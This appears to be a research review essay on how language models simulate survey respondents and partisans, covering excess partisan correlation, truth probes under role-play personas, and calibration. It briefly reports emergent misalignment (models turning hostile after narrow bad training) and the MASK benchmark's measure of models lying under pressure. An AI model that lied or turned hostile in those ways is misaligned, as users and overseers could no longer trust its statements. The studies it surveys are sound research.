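Researchers take people who have already answered a survey, put a short profile of each person in a prompt, and ask the model the same questions. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Geonwoo Bang, Dongho Kim and Moohong Min listed each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and told the model to answer "as this person would" with a single number. When possible, they used the probabilities the model gave to each number to draw one answer at random. If the model gives "strongly oppose" a 60% chance for Marta's profile, about 60% of the answers drawn for that profile will be "strongly oppose".

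The simplest score compares how many real and simulated people chose each answer to each question. A simulation can score well on this even if it is wrong about which views go together. Suppose half of a party's supporters favor a carbon tax and half favor more spending on veterans, and the two views are unrelated. A simulation in which the same half favors both would still match both totals. Researchers therefore also compare how answers to different questions correlate among real and simulated people.

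*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) treats a person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measures the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. On the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey about voting and partisanship, the distance for the hardest-to-match respondents was 28% to 37% greater with six language models than with another group of real people. Drawing every answer independently from the human totals, without a language model, made it 25% greater. The models did slightly worse than this baseline, even though each of its simulated people held opinions that were unrelated to one another. The baseline did have the advantage of using the real answers of the group it was imitating.

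Two samples of real people also differ a little. To allow for this, Bang and colleagues randomly split the respondents in each of their surveys into two halves and measured how much the halves differed.

### Simulated partisans agree too much

Bang and colleagues used three American surveys with 2,762 respondents in total. The surveys covered opinions on subjects such as climate policy, taxes, abortion and veterans' care, but not factual claims like Marta's. The results therefore show whether models can reproduce each party's positions.

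Across the three surveys, simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. The results below compare all three models on one of the surveys. Each number is the simulated figure divided by the human one, so a perfect simulation would score 1. Comparing two human samples gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.20.

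| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated opinions | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The last row is more dramatic than the two above it because it combines them. If the parties are equally large, their averages are d apart and answers within each party have a standard deviation of s, then party explains

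(d/2)² / ((d/2)² + s²)

of the variance. Take an invented question on which real Democrats and Republicans are 1 point apart, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Party explains 10% of the variance. Now multiply the gap by 2.23 and the spread by 0.41, as in the GPT-6.1-Sol column, and party explains 77%. By then, knowing which party someone supports is nearly enough to predict their answer.

GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed model from OpenAI and the only frontier model in the study, was the most extreme on every measure. Bang and colleagues conclude that the problem doesn't lessen with scale. But GPT-6.1-Sol gave all of a person's answers in one response and could keep them consistent, whereas the two smaller models answered each question separately. This difference may explain some of the gap between GPT-6.1-Sol and the other models, and researchers would need to run GPT-6.1-Sol one question at a time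 to find out. It doesn't excuse the mismatch with the human data, because real people also answer a survey in one sitting.

The obvious remedies did little. When the prompt added that real people often hold mixed views, the correlation between unrelated opinions fell by at most about 15%, and members of the same party became even more alike. More random sampling and invented life stories lowered the correlation mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated respondents switched sides on a question 15% to 18% of the time when asked again, compared with 8.1% for real respondents asked again ten days later.

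Bang and colleagues got closer to the human data by writing disagreements into the profile, for example that a strong Democrat has noticeably more conservative views on taxes than people with similar politics. When the profile named only some of the topics, opinions on the others stayed about as correlated as before. The models seem to give the party's position on a topic unless the profile says otherwise.

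### Where the excess agreement comes from

Models must have learned which views and phrases mark each party. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small models that they were a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user and asked how likely they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. The two personas' ratings differed by an average of 0.08 points for plain tweets and 1.02 points for tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The prompt was the same for both kinds of tweet, so the tweets themselves must have caused the wider gap, though their claims could have mattered as much as their phrasing.

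A model's knowledge of the markers explains why its simulated parties differ, but not why they differ more than real ones do. A model that had learned exactly how often each party's supporters hold each view, and answered at those rates, would also reproduce the disagreements within each party.

The exaggeration might come from the training text. People who write a lot about politics online feel more strongly about it than most, and political scientists have long found that opinions on different issues are most strongly correlated among people who follow politics closely. A model that learned about Democrats from such writers would simulate a party of activists, and Bang and colleagues compare their simulated public to "a population of ideologues".

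If this were the main cause, base models should have the problem worst, since they have only learned to predict that text. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when it compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions on questions from a Pew panel. When the models answered as one person at a time, the base models came closer to the human distribution and better preserved the differences between demographic groups. The fine-tuned models were generally better at directly estimating how a group's answers would be distributed. So a fine-tuned model may estimate quite accurately how divided a party is and still give the typical member's answers every time it is asked to simulate an individual.

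Some of Bang and colleagues' profiles said how closely a person followed politics and what they valued, without listing specific disagreements. With these profiles, simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.44 times as correlated as real people's for Qwen and 1.82 times for Gemma. With profiles that described hobbies and daily routines instead, the figures were 1.52 and 1.93, so the political details hardly helped. This could mean that political engagement has little to do with the excess correlation, or that the models were trained on too little text by people who rarely follow politics to predict how such a person would answer.

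The prompts probably contribute too. A profile that lists six facts about Marta, two of them political, gives politics much more weight than it has in her working day. Bang and colleagues tested a method that gave the model a life story without stating a party, and they matched the stories to real respondents afterward. On two of the surveys, after they adjusted the answers to fit the overall human totals, the gap between the parties was about half the human gap in three of four cases and smaller still in the fourth. With profiles that stated the party, it was 1.2 to 1.8 times the human gap. Some of that drop comes from imperfect matching, since a story assigned to a Republican may not sound like a Republican's. But the drop is large enough to suggest that naming the party matters a good deal.

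Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, also found that explicit labels have large effects. They gave seven models 200,000 invented personas and had them take the political compass test. Adding a right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economic questions. Even without labels, the largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the compass across personas, compared with 14% to 35% for the smallest. Larger models may follow a persona more closely, which would fit GPT-6.1-Sol's extreme results.

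Some of the excess agreement is unrelated to politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees who had taken a survey about their attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. The simulated employees used a narrower range of the answer scale than the real ones. They also showed statistically significant indirect links between attitudes and outcomes on four of seven paths where the human data had none.

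Most plausibly, fine-tuned models imitate a typical person with the traits listed in the prompt, and when the prompt names a party, they emphasize that trait most. It is still unclear how much the partisan training text adds to this effect. One test would be to compare simulated respondents only with real people who follow politics closely. If the training text is responsible, most of the simulated respondents' excess partisanship should disappear in that comparison.

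### A member's answer or an outsider's guess

A simulated Democrat could also be wrong by answering as Republicans imagine a Democrat would. Most survey questions can't detect this, because people in both parties know roughly where Democrats stand on issues such as abortion. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used questions about the parties themselves, which members and outsiders answer differently.

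In a 2022 Pew survey, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality, intelligence and open-mindedness. Kang and colleagues calculated a hostility gap, the difference between how partisans rate their own party and how the other side rates it. Among real people, the gap was 1.63 for Democrats and 1.61 for Republicans. The table shows the gaps for five base models, first with a short question-and-answer profile and then with a long life story in interview form.

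| | Short profile, Democrats | Short profile, Republicans | Long interview, Democrats | Long interview, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Kang and colleagues produced the interviews by having base models answer open-ended questions about an invented person's life, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The interviews averaged about 2,500 tokens. Using them widened the gap in every model, but never to the human level. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because with the two Qwen models, a much shorter life story from an earlier method produced a larger gap for Democrats than the interview did. On another set of questions, rejecting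 contradictory answers brought the simulated distribution 41% closer to the human one for Democrats and 54% closer for Republicans.

Kang and colleagues interpret the weak results from short profiles as a sign that the model adopts the persona only shallowly. That seems right, but adopting a persona shallowly is different from answering as an outsider would. People tend to overestimate how much the other party dislikes them, so a model that gave the answers outsiders expect should produce a gap above 1.6. With a short profile, Mistral-Small's Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same ratings, which looks more like a failure to adopt the persona.

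GPT-4o, a fine-tuned model that Kang and colleagues ran with a more elaborate method, came closer to the stereotype. Its hostility gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 were also smaller than the human ones, but dividing each gap by its reported effect size shows that its answers varied only about half as much as people's. It rarely chose the strongest ratings, such as calling the other side "a lot more immoral". The low variation matches what Bang and colleagues found in GPT-6.1-Sol, but the smaller gaps contrast with their results. The two studies used different tasks, judging a party's character and choosing policies, and also wrote their personas differently, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

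Data that Kang and colleagues used for another test would allow a more decisive comparison. The data come from Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues, who asked partisans how they rated each party and how they thought the other side rated each party. Researchers could check whether a simulated Democrat's ratings are closer to real Democrats' ratings or to Republicans' guesses about those ratings.

Those data also come closer to factual belief than the hostility ratings do. "How do Democrats rate Republicans?" has a correct answer, because Democrats took the survey too, and partisans on both sides get it wrong in a predictable direction. Kang and colleagues measured the error by subtracting the actual rating from the guessed one. For real Republicans, it was 1.18. With short profiles, the simulated error ranged from −0.77 in Llama, whose partisans expected the other side to be kinder than it was,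 to 4.50 in Qwen2.5. With long interviews, the errors in these two models were 1.01 and 1.06, although Qwen2's was still far too high at 2.72. A model with a rich enough persona can therefore reproduce a partisan error at about the right size. It could do so because it has learned what partisans believe about each other, or just what they say in surveys.

### Changing the motive

If a model has learned why partisans answer as they do, its answers should change when their reasons change. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* by repeating, with language models, four political experiments that had involved 8,558 people. Motivated reasoning is reasoning directed by a goal, either to reach a particular conclusion or to get the answer right. Congenial inference in a survey is an example of reasoning toward a particular conclusion.

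In one experiment, people read about a 2007 energy law, and some also learned which party supported it. Some were told they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which gave them a reason to side with their party. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them a reason to think it through. The first instruction moved people toward their party's position, but the second made no difference. The other experiments used doubts about scientific evidence, signs that the parties were far apart, and reminders that a policy would affect the reader personally.

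Pate and colleagues gave the same texts to ten models without assigning them a persona, then checked whether the conditions that raised support most among people also raised it most in the models. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate, only three were reliably above zero, and the highest was 0.53. They couldn't calculate many others because the models often declined to give an opinion. Only three models answered often enough to be compared in all four experiments.

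In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Saloni Dash and colleagues gave models personas with traits such as a political affiliation or a gender, then had them judge headlines and evidence. Pate and colleagues describe the effect of these personas as a bias similar to motivated reasoning.

Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. A study like Dash's compares one identity with another. A model can produce a difference between them if it has learned which conclusions each side tends to reach, much as it learns which words each side uses. Pate and colleagues changed the motive instead. Telling Marta that she will have to justify her party affiliation gives her a reason to defend her party. A model without an assigned party has no party to defend, so its failure to react like a person isn't very surprising.

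A smaller check by Pate and colleagues is therefore more informative. They repeated one experiment using detailed personas that included party and ideology. The experiment measured support for fracking and carbon nanotubes after people had read scientific information that someone had tried to politicize. The personas changed the models' answers, but the answers still didn't follow the human pattern, and no correlation reached 0.24. This suggests that partisan personas reproduce a party's conclusions more readily than its members' susceptibility to motivated reasoning. However, the experiment had only 12 conditions to compare, so it could easily have missed a moderate resemblance, and it manipulated trust in science more than party loyalty.

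An experiment by Bang and colleagues suggests that simulated people can respond to their circumstances in the right direction but far too strongly. The experiment used an earlier study in which people read a news story on a topic such as crime or terrorism, then rated how much the government should spend on it. The stories shifted people's ratings on the relevant topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They shifted the ratings of Qwen's simulated respondents by 0.64, though the pattern of effects across topics was similar (r = 0.85).

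### The wrong target for factual questions

All of these comparisons use people's survey answers as the standard. That may be good enough for opinions, but on political facts, a model that matches the answers perfectly also reproduces those people give to support their party rather than to report what they believe.

Graham found average party gaps of about 19 points in ordinary answers and 14 when researchers discouraged expressive ones. A simulation with a 19-point gap would match ordinary survey data. One that reproduced what partisans say when rewarded for accuracy would have a gap nearer 14 points, and researchers would conclude that it understated the division between the parties. Some methods build in this problem. Bang and colleagues, for instance, adjust simulated answers until they match the real totals for each party. On a factual question, this would reduce an exaggerated gap to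 the ordinary one, which still includes expressive answers.

Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the purpose. A pollster who wants to predict next month's poll should want the expressive part included, since the respondents will supply it too, but someone who wants to know what Republicans believe about unemployment should want it left out.

Some evidence suggests that what simulated people say matches what they believe more closely than it does for real people. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys, two American and one South Korean. The real respondents had rated how accurate various false claims were, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share them. Among real people, the correlation between belief and willingness to share was 0.61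 for health claims, 0.42 for climate claims and 0.34 for the political claims in the Korean survey. The models systematically overstated these correlations. Choi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate, and note that people often share to express an identity or for entertainment.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of Marta, who posts a claim she doesn't rely on. A model that ties sharing to belief too tightly would tend to predict that she believes her own post. But simulated surveys exaggerate correlations nearly everywhere, including between climate policy and veterans' care, so Choi and colleagues' result may not reflect anything specific about how models treat sharing. It would be useful to check whether the models exaggerate the link between belief and sharing more than other links in the same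 survey.

### Paying a simulated partisan

A more direct test would repeat the payment experiments with simulated partisans, but no study seems to have done this. Pate and colleagues came closest by giving models accuracy instructions, but these concerned policy opinions and mostly went to models without a party.

Researchers would start with factual questions that real Democrats and Republicans have already answered with and without payment for correct answers. Simulated Democrats and Republicans would answer the same questions, and half of the prompts would add that the person earns $2 for each correct answer. This would test whether the model has learned how the promise of money changes a partisan's answers. Among real partisans, paying for correct answers narrows the gap between the parties by about a third on average.

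The remaining prompts should mention money too, because simulated people overreact to changes in wording and any new sentence might shift their answers. These prompts could promise a fixed sum regardless of accuracy, as Rholes and Wabitsch did for some of their participants.

If payment doesn't change the gap between simulated partisans, the model may have learned that partisans sincerely believe their claims, or it may be bad at simulating how any motive affects what people say. A nonpolitical comparison would help distinguish these explanations. For example, the model could simulate a job applicant describing their experience first to an employer and then to someone who will check it. If the applicant becomes more modest but the partisan's answers stay the same, the problem is specific to politics.

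The gap might instead disappear completely. The request for correct answers may have prompted the model to drop the partisan persona and answer as a helpful assistant, which is more likely than the model having learned that partisans make these claims just for show. A jump in accuracy would be evidence of a dropped persona, since payment didn't make Bullock and colleagues' respondents more accurate. For example, if a simulated warehouse manager can suddenly give the unemployment rate to one decimal place, the model is probably no longer simulating that person.

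The most interesting result would be that payment narrows the partisan gap in the model about as much as it does in people, and on the same questions, while errors from ordinary ignorance remain. Payment reduced the human gap on some economic questions but not on several about COVID-19, so a model that shrank every gap by a third would at best have learned a general rule about surveys. Even a good match could come from articles about these experiments in the training text. To check for this, researchers would need to include questions about events after the model's training ended and pay a new sample of real people to answer them.

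## Whether a model treats a persona's claims as true

A model playing a member of Marta's party may write that unemployment is rising while still processing the claim as false. Payment experiments wouldn't reveal this, because they only measure answers. Researchers have looked for evidence of it in the model's activations as it processes the claim and in how it uses the claim afterward.

### How a truth probe works

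To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Each statement becomes a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define a simple version of the probe as

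p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where h is the list of activations minus its average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until true statements mostly get positive totals and false ones negative totals. The weights then define a "truth direction", and a new statement's total shows how far it lies toward the true or the false side.

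A probe can be accurate on its training material and still measure something other than truth. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities, those from layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly. But they labeled true negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false, and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds correctly. When judging a sentence required arithmetic or counting, probes could detect its truth only in later layers. "Unemployment has risen since January" requires comparing two figures, so a probe trained on the locations of cities may classify it less accurately than simple facts.

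### Challenging a claim and reasoning from it

A probe reading is more convincing when the model's behavior matches it. For planted facts such as the 450°F cake, Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model would defend the claim and reason from it. In one of the harder tests, a second model argued against the planted fact for four turns. In another, they told the model in the prompt that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.

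A model can defend a claim or reason from it without believing it. It might defend the claim because the character it is playing never backs down, or reason from the claim only because it just came up in the conversation. If the claim is a signal like Marta's, the model should defend it without reasoning from it.

### Role-play and deeper training

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied truth probes and both behavioral tests to 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Niccolò Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B.

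For each persona, another model wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have accepted and 120 false claims on matching topics that the person would probably have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. All 240 claims are false today, so if what the model treats as true hasn't changed, a probe that measures only truth should score the two sets alike.

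Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- In-context examples gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the person.
- Ordinary persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character.
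- Open Character Training started from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview. Another model answered questions in that character, and the researchers trained the target model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. They then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, models trained on insecure code became hostile. The models they tested were trained on bad medical advice, and the Llama model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time.

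They rescaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If false statements average −2 and true ones +2, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.25. For the challenge test, they wrote the false claim into the model's own previous turn and replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the response maintained the claim. In the reasoning test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

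| | Probe shift toward "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the probe's readings, although the model had adopted the personas well. It identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, and a judge model scored its answers about life and the world 86.8 out of 100 for being in character. When challenged, it often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. The model seems to have learned what Darwin would say without treating it as true.

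Character training went further by making the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The same training had weaker effects on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, which defended 41.6% of the persona's false claims and reasoned from 53.8% of them.

The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. The persona rows use claims that the persona would have accepted. The probe shift for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and its behavioral figures come from 390 false statements on many subjects. The +0.124 for character training is the shift for the persona's falsehoods minus the shift for the matched ones. It also comes from layer 30, while the misalignment figure comes from layer 56. At layer 56, the same difference was still higher for character training (+0.201) than for ordinary fine-tuning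 (−0.029).

The 56% defense rate needs careful interpretation because the misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, including controls such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the behavioral tests partly measure a general rigidity. A model that defends anything it appears to have said will pass a challenge test whether or not its beliefs have changed.

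Even under the shallower methods, falsehoods that the persona would have accepted scored as less false than matched falsehoods. The system prompt lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, including simple truths, probably in part because chat formatting shifts all the scores. But at layer 30 it lowered the scores of the persona's falsehoods by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for the matched falsehoods. At layer 56, the difference went in the same direction for all 15 personas under prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, and for 14 of 15 under character training.

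After ordinary fine-tuning, the persona's falsehoods registered as less false but still well short of true, scoring 0.43 on the rescaled measure, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona would also have accepted. The model's behavior was similarly selective, as it defended 64.9% of those true statements, 14.2% of the persona's falsehoods and 0.5% of the matched falsehoods.

Part of this effect may depend little on the particular person. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 32 biographical facts about the other personas instead, the gap fell only from 0.88 to 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects still produced a gap of 0.33. A few old-fashioned life stories may make the model treat old ideas in general as more likely. In Qwen 3 8B, however, only the matching biography produced the gap.

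### Giving the model a party

The closest study to a partisan version is Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee's *Persona Perspectives* (2026). They trained truth probes, without any persona, on uncontroversial facts from Wikipedia and minimally altered false versions of them. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and applied the same probes to 360 disputed claims on 12 topics, such as climate change, COVID-19 and election integrity. One claim was that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. Another model had predicted which side would endorse each claim.

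The main probe gave claims expected of liberals a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative persona. Claims expected of conservatives scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but the probe still classified many of them as false. This matched the model's answers, since it rarely denied climate change even when told to answer as a conservative. Accuracy on uncontroversial facts stayed high under both personas, though for one of the three kinds of probe it fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

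*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a similar pattern. A model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or vice versa, while its representation of unrelated information mostly stays the same. The paper suggests that the model may be responding to a role that the conversation cues.

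One sentence of instruction reversed the probe's reading of many disputed claims, whereas 300 training examples barely moved its reading of Darwin's claims. Disputed claims may be easier to move because a model has read confident statements from both sides about election fraud, for example, while hardly anyone now argues for the aether. The two experiments also read the activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement, and Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the last token before the reply, when the model is about to agree or disagree.

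### What the probe may be measuring instead

A probe reading taken just before the reply may reflect the answer the model is about to give. With no persona, a model usually affirms true statements and rejects false ones, so a probe trained in that setting could learn to detect upcoming agreement and look just as accurate as one that detects truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only where the model complies with its instructions can't tell the truth from the prescribed answer. When training included labeled examples from a rival context, the probe separated true from false perfectly in the paper's main test. Kozlowski and colleagues could similarly train a probe on uncontroversial facts while the model plays characters who lie about them.

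The truth probe might also be measuring approval. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. This preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it had not been trained to do so. In one model, the average scores for true and false statements were almost two standard deviations apart. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the default persona and below them under an evil persona.

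Approval is especially likely to be mistaken for truth when the persona is partisan. Kozlowski and colleagues also measured where about 9,500 common words fell between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad" in the model's activations. With no persona, the two measures were unrelated. Liberal words tended to fall closer to "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as conservative words did under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). If a truth probe partly measures approval, a partisan's claims could score as true just because they belong to the partisan's side. A claim that scored as true for that reason would be closer to an identity-signaling belief than to a world-model belief.

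A truth probe may also respond to how familiar a claim is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that truthfulness probes may not measure truth, and that probes often pick up features that merely accompany their target. Slocum and colleagues found that one of their probes relied partly on how normal a text seemed. "Unemployment is rising" may well appear in thousands of posts whichever way the rate is moving, so its wording could seem normal even when it is false. A probe that responds to how often people say something would then classify the false slogan as true.

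Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence, but they have some evidence that the probes measure more than that. They trained another probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would accept from those it would reject. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not simply measuring what the persona would say. The truth probe's scores also predicted which claims fine-tuned models would defend. The models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. More plausible claims might both score higher and be defended more often, but a weaker link remained when the researchers used the change in each claim's score during training instead of the score itself.

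Slocum and colleagues give the best reason for caution about Kozlowski and colleagues' result. When they planted false claims by prompt alone, ordinary truth probes scored most of the claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, even though the model often dropped the claims when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to find any difference between planted falsehoods and genuine truths, could usually identify the planted claims. That doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, since they may carry other traces of how they were planted. A partisan prompt could likewise change an ordinary probe's scores without leading the model to defend or use a claim, and Kozlowski and colleagues didn't test whether the model would do either.

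Another way of reading activations, the "Jacobian lens", might help. It translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used it in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where they put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B. The model usually named the prompt as its source when it went along with these facts. When it processed text written as if the facts were true, the lens showed words like "false" and "incorrect" in its activations.

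Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, each with its fact in the prompt. After that, the lens rarely showed the words even for new false facts, although the model still gave in more easily when challenged than one trained on a single fact. For a partisan persona, the lens could detect when a model writes "rising" while its activations still point toward "false".

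### Statements, neutral answers and actions

The MASK benchmark by Ren and colleagues uses only the model's outputs. It compares what the model states under pressure with the belief shown by its neutral answers, and compares that belief with the recorded truth. The model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept it. Measuring accuracy and honesty separately matters because a model can improve on one without the other. Among the early 2025 models tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

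If a model had learned Marta's claim only as something partisans say, S would differ from B when the model played a partisan, and B would match T. If it had learned the claim as a fact, S and B would both be "rising".

Ren and colleagues didn't design the benchmark for this use. They left out clear role-play, which may not involve real deceit, and claims that are subjective or widely debated. A neutral question also goes to the Assistant rather than the simulated partisan. To find out what the partisan believes, researchers could have the model write as the same partisan without an audience, for example in a private diary.

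Partisan material can also change the answers of a model with no assigned persona. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, including *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a political position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism.

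After the models read partisan text, their stated positions consistently moved toward the text's side. Their choices also changed, but less consistently in that direction. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its choices, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its positions and 25.6% of its choices.

This looks a little like Marta, whose words follow her party more closely than her actions do. Tool choices may also be a noisier measure, since a model might choose differently the second time even if it hadn't read anything. Geng and colleagues didn't measure activations, and they asked for opinions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, so their study can't show whether reading changes what a model treats as true.

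Their follow-up test gives more direct evidence of how the shift happens. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each survey question made no consistent difference to how much the answers moved. The models seem to have responded more to the general outlook of the text than to particular arguments, as we would expect if they were inferring what kind of person was speaking.

### From Darwin to Marta

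The historical results show that a model can speak fluently as someone who holds a false belief while its activations and later answers mostly follow the modern consensus. This is limited evidence about politics, because Sturgeon and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their statements to exclude anything still debatable today, which rules out much of what parties argue about. A disputed claim may have no settled consensus for the model to follow. "Unemployment is rising" is an intermediate case, because an official figure exists but partisans often contradict it.

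Nixon was the persona closest to modern party politics. In Llama with 32 biographical facts, his gap was 0.26, one of the two smallest, compared with an average of 0.88. This is weak evidence about partisans, because his statements covered misconceptions of his time and his gap in Qwen 3 8B was nearer the average.

A larger difference between Darwin and Marta is sincerity. Darwin presumably believed in the aether, so a model that fully adopted his outlook should defend the claim and reason from it. A model that portrayed Marta equally well should defend her claim without reasoning from it, so the reasoning test alone could not distinguish an excellent portrayal of her from shallow role-play.

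No study seems to have run Sturgeon and colleagues' full design with present-day partisans. A partisan version would start with checkable false claims that, according to surveys, one party's supporters endorse much more often than the other's. Researchers would pair each one with a false claim on the same topic that neither party makes. The paired claims should be about equally common in the training text, because otherwise the party's claim might score higher just from appearing more often. Researchers can check this for models with public training data.

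They would then get the model to adopt personas who support each party, through prompting, fine-tuning on partisan posts and deeper character training. The probes would need to be trained on examples from several personas and read both at the end of the statement and just before the reply. They would also need to be tested on opinions that the party likes, such as "Our governor is doing a great job". If a persona raised the scores of these opinions as much as those of factual claims, the probe would probably be measuring approval.

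The behavioral tests would need two supporters of the same party who have both posted that unemployment is rising. The prompt would not say which of them meant it, only that one, like Tom, had urged a grandson not to quit a job and that the other, like Marta, had recently raised wages to attract applicants. A friend from the party would then challenge each of them, and each would have to decide what to offer a new employee.

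If both supporters defended the post but only the Tom-like one offered low pay, the model would be distinguishing a sincere belief from a signal. If both offered low pay, it would be treating the post as a sincere belief regardless of what the person had done. If neither did, the role-play might be too shallow to affect decisions, and researchers could repeat the test after deeper character training.

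## Effects on calibration

Researchers can ask a language model simulating a partisan how likely it is that unemployment is rising. The answer may accurately estimate what the partisan's friends would say but not what the official figures will show. Researchers can distinguish the two by computing calibration scores against both the friends' answers and the official figures.

### Scoring a probability

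Researchers check calibration with a reliability table, which groups a model's answers by stated confidence and shows how many in each group were right. In the invented example below, a model portrays a member of Marta's party and gives probabilities for 100 checkable claims. Reliability tables do not usually include the last column.

| Probability the model gives | Number of claims | Share of these claims that are true | How often party members affirm them |
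|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 40% | 80% |

These probabilities are perfectly calibrated as forecasts of what party members will say, but they are too high as estimates of what is true, and the error grows with the model's confidence. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and outcome weighted by the number of claims, is zero when measured against what party members say and 0.18 when measured against the truth.

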